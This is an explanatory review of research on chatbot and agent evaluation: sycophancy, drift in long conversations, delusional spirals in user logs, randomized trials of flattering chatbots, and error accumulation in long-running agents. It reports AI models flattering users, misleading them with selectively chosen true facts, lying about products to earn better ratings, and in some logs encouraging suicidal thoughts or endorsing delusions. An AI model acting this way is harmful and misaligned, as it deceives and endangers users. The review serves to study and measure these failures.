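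Reducing sycophancy also made models less warm, which a buyer who looked only at sycophancy would miss. When the researchers instructed models to put accuracy first, GPT-6-Astra's sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, but its warmth failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's warmth failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Without that instruction, Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic model and also the least warm, failing 26.4% of the warmth scenarios.

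The trade-off isn't fixed. A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, cut GPT-6-Astra's sycophancy failures to 8.2% without making it colder, though the researchers had tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules. All eight models followed the rule about changing position when the user brings good evidence, with or without the accuracy instruction. By the earlier definitions, these models' problem is a high $Y$, and they show no sign of a low $R$.

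More turns raised sycophancy in some studies but not all. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which used medical questions, 6.99% of multi-turn responses were sycophantic, compared with 2.53% of single-turn ones. The increase appeared in four of five models, and multi-turn rates ranged from 0.41% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.12% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested reasoning about images, multi-turn pressure made sycophantic reasoning less likely than single-turn pressure did on every set of questions except one about pathology images, where the odds were about 2.4 times as high.

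The content of a user's objections can matter more than their number. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small models. Repeating a wrong opinion over several rounds swayed all three more often than stating it once. But objections with no content swayed Gemma-2-9B on only 0.8% of questions and Mistral-7B on 10.7%, the lowest rate for each model. Empty objections swayed Llama-3.1-8B on 38.6% of questions, slightly more than the 32.8% for an opinion stated once.

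### What a model knows about the user

People often return to a chatbot that can draw on weeks of their messages or a stored summary of them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 38 American students to use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, and each sent an average of 90 queries. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

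The researchers tested each model with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile that summarized what the history revealed about the student. The table shows how often replies without context were sycophantic, and the estimated change in percentage points with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | With conversation history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
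| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

This is better evidence for the ranking claim than either SPINE or FIGS provides. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sycophantic model without context, but adding the estimated increase puts it at roughly 75% with a memory profile, far above GPT 5.1. A buyer who tested both models with an empty history would have picked the wrong one for a product with memory. These totals are approximate because the increases come from a regression that also accounts for differences between users, and there were only ten scenarios.

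The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect the instruction had more effect than the information about the user. Commercial memory features may work differently. When OpenAI reviewed the GPT-4o update, it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect.

Even irrelevant text made some models more agreeable. When the researchers replaced a student's history with unrelated conversations of the same length, sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those conversations contained no user opinions or personal details, so this part of the increase looks more like drift than a response to the user.

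### Losing character

Drift is hard to measure from replies alone, because a model's tone also changes with the subject. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead recorded the internal activity of three open models. Each model answered the same questions both as itself and as 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester. The researchers subtracted the average activity for the characters from the average for the normal assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. They could then track how far along that direction a model's replies fell as a conversation went on.

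Coding and how-to questions kept the models near their normal position, but they drifted away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the model's activity within its normal range along the axis made such replies less common without reducing its abilities.

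Lu and colleagues found that the subject of a conversation affected drift, so length alone is a poor predictor of it. An evaluator could run a hundred turns of programming questions and see nothing wrong with a model that would behave badly after a few turns with a lonely user.

Models may also drift in long coding sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) gave 23 models the record of long coding sessions and compared their later behaviour with their behaviour after filler text. Some models drifted substantially, mainly in their tone and in how they described themselves. Neither the model's maker nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted how far it would drift. All 23 models continued sessions that another model had produced, so the study doesn't show how much they would drift in their own sessions.

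Long coding sessions often outgrow the amount of text a model can read, and the software then replaces the earlier part with a summary. In ContextEcho, summarizing did not reliably undo the drift, but a single reminder of how the assistant should behave largely did. Wrong answers can also persist after a reset. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) gives examples in which very small models answered correctly in a clean context but, after pressure from the user and an ordinary reset, still gave the wrong answer they had argued for, such as that McDonald's objectively makes the best burgers.

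Models can also lose track of their instructions. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work from 2024 that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. The hypothesized cause was that the instructions at the start have less influence as the text after them grows. The 2024 work used Llama 2, which is now several generations old.

### Safeguards in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training might degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI published no failure rates with this statement, but it can examine far more long conversations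 than outside researchers can, and it had little to gain from admitting the problem.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new test of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail in them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in longer conversations, but did not explain how it calculated that figure. On a separate set of more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91% between two versions of GPT-5. Those standards are open to dispute, since clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

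Such conversations are rare enough that an ordinary sample can miss them. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is over a million of its more than 700 million weekly users.

Warning signs can also appear across several conversations that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced short notes that carry information about a serious risk from one chat to the next for a limited time. In tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within one long conversation, the gains were 50% and 16%, respectively. OpenAI reported only the improvements, so a reader can't tell how often the models still fail. No outside group has the conversations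 needed to check these figures.

### Chat logs from people who were harmed

Outside researchers have had to rely on people who volunteer their logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Some believed they had made a scientific breakthrough, such as faster-than-light travel, and others believed they had awakened a conscious machine. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o.

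The 4,761 conversations had a median of 14 messages but a mean of about 82, because some were extremely long. On average, each person had exchanged more than 20,000 messages. Even a test of one long conversation would have captured only a small part of what happened to them.

A language model labelled the messages. The paper gives two figures for the share of the chatbots' messages that showed signs of sycophancy, one above 70% and the other above 80%. Both are too high if sycophancy means siding with the user against the evidence, because one of the labels covered replies that only summarised what the user had said to show understanding. In FIGS, such replies would usually count as courtesy. A more telling result is that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed great importance to the user or the user's ideas.

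After a message in which the user or the AI expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Moore and colleagues consider it possible both that such talk keeps people in the conversation and that people who are already deeply involved are more likely to talk that way.

The researchers also checked by hand 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. OpenAI had warned about these failures, but the figures don't distinguish early messages from late ones, so they can't confirm that the length of the conversation caused them.

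*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) used these logs to study who was influencing whom. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no effect on the user. This is what one would expect if agreement from each side led to more agreement from the other, though a good fit doesn't prove cause.

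*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which even a perfectly logical user can become confident in a false belief after talking with a sycophantic chatbot. In the model, restricting the chatbot to true statements makes this less common but doesn't prevent it.

A chatbot can mislead a user with true statements. Suppose there are ten pieces of evidence about a user's theory. Five should each double the odds that it is true, and five should each halve them, so all ten together leave the odds unchanged. If the chatbot mentions only the five favourable pieces, and the user takes them for a fair sample, the odds rise from even to $2^5$, or 32 to 1, which makes the user about 97% sure. A chatbot that follows the user's opinion then becomes even more likely to leave out the other five. A grader who looked at one reply at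 a time would find nothing wrong, because each statement is true.

The logs can't show how often any of this happens. The researchers looked for people who had suffered harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion, so they had no comparison group of heavy users who were fine. The logs also can't show how these 19 people would have fared without a chatbot. Trials that assign people to different chatbots and follow them for weeks are better suited to that question.

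## When immediate satisfaction and later benefit diverge

Moore and colleagues studied the logs of 19 people who used chatbots very heavily. These people or their families later blamed the chatbots for harm. A company that judged its product by usage would have counted them among its most satisfied customers.

Three quantities are easy to confuse. *Liking* is how much a user enjoys or approves of a reply when it arrives. *Return* is whether the user comes back. *Benefit* is whether the user is better off later.

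Immediate satisfaction, return visits and later benefit often go together. Someone asks for a spreadsheet formula, likes the clear answer, comes back the next week with another question, and finds at the end of the quarter that the totals were right. The three can diverge when someone asks whether to drop a friend after an argument and the chatbot says yes. That person may feel better at once and come back after the next argument, but have fewer friends a year later. A good answer can also lead to fewer return visits, because a person whose tax question is settled has no reason to ask it again.

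In one trial, students used an app more than required and also benefited from it. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a well-being app on students, who had to use it twice a week and used it on an average of 3.49 days a week. They maintained more positive emotion over time than a control group, but the app had no effect on negative emotion. Use varied widely between students, and these averages don't show that the students who used the app most gained the most.

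In the earlier formula $b = g - v$, $g$ is the effect of eagerness on votes and $v$ is its effect on later value. A trial can estimate $v$ by randomly assigning people to more and less eager versions of the same model and then following them.

### After one conversation

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took the writer's side or didn't. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version of the model instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. Participants completed each experiment in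 one sitting.

People who talked to the agreeable version rated its replies 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict. The effects on judgement were more than twice as large when people only imagined the dilemma, so tests with invented situations may exaggerate them. The two groups were about equally likely to describe their chatbot as objective or fair, which suggests that people couldn't easily correct for the flattery when they rated the replies.

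Because the other chatbot criticised the user, the experiment can't separate the effect of agreement from that of criticism. The researchers had also asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, so some may have been right not to apologise. They didn't check what participants did afterwards. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people, which also tested the effects of a single interaction.

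*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, one of which works much like a preference arena. In that study, 500 people talked for three turns with each of three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, in random order. One version was sycophantic, one was challenging, and one was neutral, presenting several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Participants then chose the version they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic version received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

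### After weeks of use

The same researchers then followed a different group of 1,364 American adults for three weeks, after randomly assigning each person to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were asked to have 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbot remembered nothing between conversations. In the chatbot groups, 15.7% of people did not complete all 12 conversations. In the group without a chatbot, which only had to fill in surveys, 10% dropped out.

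Throughout the three weeks, people found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after talking to it. They still preferred friends and family for personal advice, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 points compared with 5.70).

Most of the other comparisons between the sycophantic and neutral groups showed no significant difference, including those for mood, time spent with other people, how well participants felt other people understood them, and intellectual humility. Of the four main outcomes, only the preference for advice from the chatbot changed. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, though the researchers had preregistered it.

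Dropout is unlikely to explain the difference in social satisfaction. As a rough check, suppose the 0.19-point gap came only from the 84.3% who finished. To cancel it, those who dropped out would need a gap of about one point, five times as large, in the opposite direction (0.843 × 0.19 ÷ 0.157). A bigger concern is how far the result applies to ordinary use. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, and they had to use a second program to strip leftover validation from the neutral chatbot's replies. Ordinary chatbots probably fall between the two versions.

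Together, the two studies give the best evidence so far that short tests favour at least one kind of eagerness. Most people chose the sycophantic chatbot after three turns, so $g$ is positive. Over three weeks it did no better than the neutral one on any lasting outcome the researchers measured and slightly worse on one, so $v$ is probably zero or a little below. If $g$ is positive and $v$ is not, then $b$ is positive whatever scale is used to compare them. The studies tested personal advice from a chatbot built to flatter, so they provide little evidence about coding or research.

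Sycophancy stayed appealing over three weeks, but friendliness may lose its appeal. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B that differed in how much they tried to build a relationship with the user. They created the versions by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity. At one extreme the model was cold and formal, and at the other it joked, claimed feelings and talked about itself. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, and 89% completed four weeks of short conversations every weekday.

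After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired a little of the relationship-seeking versions and warmed to the others. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. A test of one conversation would have greatly overstated the later lead in engagement, though it would have ranked the two kinds correctly for the whole month. If the trend had continued in a straight line, the lead would have disappeared after about twelve more conversations.

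People with relationship-seeking versions found them more likeable and became more attached. They reported more sadness when conversations ended, and their interest in future AI companionship was 5.8 points higher by the end. Yet the two groups did not differ measurably in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social ties).

When judging immediate appeal, people preferred moderately relationship-seeking versions and disliked the most extreme one. The earlier formula, in which each extra unit of eagerness adds the same amount to the error, is therefore a simplification that can fail for very eager models.

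Averages may also hide people who fare worse. Kirk and colleagues classified 23.0% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a possible sign of dependence in their view. They estimate that relationship-seeking behaviour adds one such person for every 23 people exposed to it. The evidence for this increase is modest, and a larger group, 45.2%, came to both like and want the chatbot more. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) warn that an average can conceal a harmed subgroup, but also that a badly designed search for subgroups can produce unreliable findings. They add that a change in a user is not necessarily harmful, because people often seek advice in order to change.

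Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned conversation topics. After a month, people who had discussed emotional and personal topics had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who had discussed British politics. The researchers then compared both groups with a separate trial of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, 87% of whom completed a survey a month later. The emotional group was no worse off than these people, while the politics group was better off. This suggests that the emotional conversations failed to provide a benefit rather than caused harm, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials.

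People's views of a chatbot can change simply because they keep using it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a summary of a personal survey, or one that had no information about them. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot, and in how competent and useful they found it, came mainly from repeated use and less from personalisation. Without a comparison group, an evaluator could easily mistake the effect of repeated use for a property of the model.

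### Heavy use and its causes

If a chatbot harms people who use it a lot, a company that maximises use will do damage. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that is relevant to this worry but can't confirm it. Participants were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT with text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. This made nine groups, with 981 people in the final sample. Everyone had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

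Fang and colleagues found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported some advantages for voice, but the updated analysis doesn't support them.

People who used the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever group they were in. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use. Loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more, heavy use may have made them lonelier, or something else, such as losing a job, may have caused both.

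The lack of an effect is also weaker evidence than it looks. People averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, so the trial mostly compared brief use of slightly different chatbots. It had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT helped or harmed anyone.

The fact that people follow a chatbot's advice does not prove that it helps them either. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) reported a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. An evaluator who counted followed advice as success would have given the chatbot a high score, but the trial found no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation.

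All of these trials can measure benefit, but they required people to come back, so researchers mostly have to ask people whether they would choose to return. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who know researchers are recording them may behave differently from people using a chatbot for their own purposes, and that people willing to take part may not be typical.

### What A/B tests select for

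Companies can use A/B tests to measure whether real users come back, but return visits don't show whether those users are better off.

A company that tries many changes and keeps only those that raise a certain number is running a selection process, even if no employee intends the result. If the number is return visits, the company will keep any change that brings people back. Better answers do that, but so might flattery, a tempting question at the end of each reply, or a confident guess in place of an "I don't know" that could send the user to a competitor. Each test leads only to keeping or dropping one change, so the selection is slow, but its effects can add up over hundreds of tests.

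How much damage this does depends on how closely return and benefit are related. Let $r$ be the effect of a change on return and $v$ its effect on benefit. Suppose that, across many proposed changes, both follow a bell curve centred on zero, with correlation $\rho$. If the company ships every change that raises return, the share of shipped changes that leave users worse off is

$$P(v < 0 \mid r > 0) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

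With a correlation of 0.5, a third of the shipped changes are harmful, although the average shipped change is beneficial. With no correlation, half are harmful and the average gain is zero. If the correlation is negative, the company's metrics improve while its changes make the product worse on average.

No study described here has measured $\rho$. It is probably positive for coding tools, since a developer soon notices if the code doesn't run. For companionship and personal advice it could be much lower. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a friendlier manner made people want more AI companionship without improving their health. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, flattery made a chatbot more attractive as an adviser without making people more satisfied with their social lives.

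Laboratories' statements about their tests only partly support this argument. OpenAI includes usage patterns among its measures, but didn't say whether they include return visits or how much weight they get. Anthropic's interest in what users actually do could refer to finishing a task as well as coming back. Companies may therefore be selecting models that bring users back, but these statements don't establish that this decides which models they release.

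The GPT-4o update is only a partial example, because OpenAI said that users in its A/B test liked the new version but didn't say that they came back more often. If OpenAI keeps to its later rule that behaviour problems can block a launch, and its other tests detect that a model flatters users, higher retention won't be enough to get that model released.

The length of an A/B test also matters because novelty fades. On the straight-line trend in Kirk and colleagues' data, the relationship-seeking models would still have led by about 9.6 points in the fifth session, after a week of weekday use. That is more than twice their lead at the end of the month, so a company that stopped its test after a week would have measured mostly the effect of novelty.

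### Ratings in hindsight

Another approach is to keep asking people for ratings, but only after they have learned the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a shopping assistant. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, the sharpest kind on offer, and can learn a product's features only by asking the chatbot.

An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot's reply shapes that expectation. Let $a_y$ be what the customer does after reading reply $y$, and $U(a_y, s)$ the value of doing it when the facts are $s$. The two kinds of rating are then roughly

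$$R_{\text{now}}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b_y}[U(a_y, s)], \qquad R_{\text{later}}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p}[U(a_y, s)]$$

Here $b_y$ is what the customer believes after reading the reply, and $p$ describes the facts, which the reply can't change. A chatbot can raise the immediate rating by making the customer too optimistic, but it can raise the later rating only by leading the customer to a better decision.

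Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. The customer wants 8K, which none of the televisions has. If the chatbot claims that one does, and the customer is 90% sure that this is true, the purchase seems worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the chatbot answers honestly, the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0. Immediate ratings therefore favour the lie. Once the television arrives, the lie is worth −1 and the honest reply is still worth 0, so the customer now prefers the honest reply.

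Liang and colleagues trained one copy of a small Llama model on immediate preferences and another on preferences given after a simulated outcome. A larger language model stood in for the customers during training. The researchers then randomly assigned 200 real people, half to each copy, and tested them across ten shopping scenarios. Participants decided whether to buy a product and then rated the chatbot. Buyers next learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

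| Measure | Trained on immediate preferences | Trained on hindsight preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings of the two assistants were so close that chance could easily explain the difference, so they didn't clearly favour the misleading one. But they didn't reflect a very large difference in how well the assistants served people.

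People who gave higher immediate ratings to the copy trained on hindsight also tended to have made better decisions, but the researchers found no significant relationship for the copy trained on immediate preferences. A quick rating may therefore be a reasonable guide to a model until a developer trains the model to maximise it. The simulated training results showed the same pattern, with satisfaction rising as the value of customers' decisions fell.

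People in this experiment made a hypothetical purchase and learned the outcome minutes later. It's easy to check whether a product meets a requirement such as 8K resolution, but most personal advice has no such clear test. Hindsight can also mislead, because good advice sometimes turns out badly by chance, and a person who judges it by the result will rate it too low.

Even when people are asked later, they may not know how a chatbot has affected them. After three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people who used the sycophantic chatbot still rated it as more helpful than others rated the neutral one. Each person had used only one kind of chatbot, so they couldn't tell how their social lives would have gone with the other. To measure such effects, evaluators have to compare groups of people who used different chatbots.

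## How small errors and unrequested actions add up in long-running agents

An agent may take a hundred steps before anyone looks at its work, whereas people who talk to a chatbot can see each reply. An early mistake can spoil the later steps unless the agent notices and repairs it.

Suppose agent A makes a mistake on 1% of its steps and never repairs one, while agent B makes a mistake on 2% but repairs nine in ten. If an evaluator marks each step before the agent can go back to it, A looks better, with 99% against 98%. On a longer job, what matters is the mistakes that remain at the end. A leaves one behind on 1% of its steps and B on only 0.2%. If $e$ is the share of steps with a mistake, $r$ the share of mistakes that the agent repairs and $n$ the number of steps, the chance of a clean finish is

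$$P_n = \big(1 - e(1-r)\big)^n$$

| Steps | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, marked before any repair | 99% | 98% |
| 10 | 90% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 300 | 5% | 55% |

B would still rank first if it repaired only six mistakes in ten. It would also rank first on a ten-step test if the evaluator marked the finished work. In this example, the misjudgment comes more from marking first attempts than from the length of the test.

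The formula assumes that one unrepaired mistake ruins the job and that mistakes are independent, so every step carries the same risk whatever happened before it. But real mistakes may cluster. An agent might make no mistakes in nine runs out of ten, then go wrong on 10% of its steps in the tenth. Its average error rate would be 1%, the same as A's, so the two would look the same in a test of single steps. Yet it would finish 90% of its 100-step jobs without a mistake, compared with 37% for A.

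*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes the assumption that errors are independent as a useful starting point that experiments have not confirmed. According to the survey, runs tend either to go fine or to go badly off course, and researchers can't yet reliably predict what causes a run to shift from one to the other.

In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. They had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee, all of which are simple tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which its performance collapsed, for instance after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and the models rarely recovered. Those models are now old, so the result is better evidence that a model's performance can vary this much between runs than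 of how often current agents fail.

### When one mistake leads to another

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether the risk of error stays the same from step to step. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total, which takes no planning or outside knowledge.

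All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model that was 99% accurate on every turn would have had an 86% chance.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong ones. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. The model also made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a string of mistakes is most likely to be followed by another mistake.

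Larger models performed better over many turns. The largest were nearly perfect after 100 correct turns, but still did worse when the history contained errors.

Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. Qwen3's reasoning versions were about as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one, perhaps because their reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. Removing the history also helped the non-reasoning models, which fits Laban and colleagues' advice to start a new conversation when one has gone wrong. Prompting models to check their answers helped less.

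Adding numbers is very different from writing software. An agent's mistakes often produce an error message, which gives it a chance to fix them, but the researchers' measure of a flawless run gave no credit for fixes. However, they also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks.

The same arithmetic has a more encouraging side. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$ and makes no repairs, the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is

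$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.5% it has the same chance of completing 138, and at 99.9% about 693. Going from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of the run but adds only half a percentage point to the score on a single-step benchmark. Short tests can therefore rank two models correctly and still badly understate how much they differ on long tasks. Sinha and colleagues argue that such tests can make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't.

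### Measuring tasks by human time

Steps are hard to count in real work, because one agent may do in a single action what another does in five. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents work on their own, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

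A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages their times, using estimates for the rest. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length.

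*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the first study to use the method, found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months. Their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, so an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon could succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 20 to 30 minutes.

An agent's time horizon doesn't show whether its results on the same task are consistent or vary between attempts. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

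Time horizons are also weak evidence of how models handle messy work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. The people it timed were new to the material, and someone who already knows a project would often finish sooner.

Some doublings of the time horizon also represent more progress than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models' results on 228 tasks. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

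### Whether the risk changes during a task

Time horizons may not reveal whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute the task would take a human, like a radioactive atom's risk of decay. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord found that this simple curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, and took this as indirect evidence that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

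People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant risk of failure would predict. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant risk would put their success rate at 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%.

Ord later changed his mind about agents too. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he cited an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

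$$S(t) = \exp\!\big[-(t/\lambda)^k\big]$$

$S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the time scale. The risk of failure is constant if $k$ is 1, and appears to fall as the task goes on if $k$ is less than 1. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

The two curves give very different results away from the 50% point. The table compares them for an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

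| | Constant risk ($k = 1$) | Falling risk ($k = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on 48-hour tasks | 6% | 20% |
| Longest tasks with 80% success | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Longest tasks with 99% success | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

A company that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred would draw very different conclusions from these two columns. Ord regards 99% horizons as very uncertain. METR doesn't publish them because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them.

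Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve fitted across different tasks can also make risk seem to fall when it doesn't. If half of all tasks carry a constant 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half a constant 10%, an agent succeeds on 63% of ten-minute tasks. If that rate of failure continued, it would succeed on 39% of twenty-minute tasks, but it succeeds on 47%. The risk is constant within every task, but it seems to fall with task length because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy half.

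Repeated runs help to separate the two explanations. In the same example, the chance that two runs of a ten-minute task both succeed is also 47%, exactly the chance of one success on a twenty-minute task. With a constant risk, doing a task twice is as hard as doing a task that is twice as long. If the risk fell during a task, the single long task would be easier than the two short runs. If the risk rose, it would be harder. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs both succeed is

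$$m_2(t) = S\big(2^{1/k}\,t\big)$$

where $k$ now describes what happens within each task. The single-run curve can't determine that $k$, but comparing it with the curve for two successes can.

Zhao applied this method to METR's records. In the main analyses, no model showed clear evidence of a falling risk. In the older of two datasets, the five most capable models showed signs of a rising risk. In the newer dataset, nine of ten leading models showed signs of a rising risk in the basic analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing.

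Zhao discusses another estimate that supports the same conclusion. The task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding in all of four runs is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary horizon. If each task carried its own constant risk of failure, that length would be four times shorter.

All of this assumes that a two-hour task is a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Longer tasks may instead be harder from the first minute. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* interprets a task's length as the strength of an opponent. The agent's chance of success depends on its strength relative to that opponent, and the curve doesn't show when in the task a failure happens. To settle the question, researchers would have to run agents repeatedly on versions of the same task cut off at different lengths.

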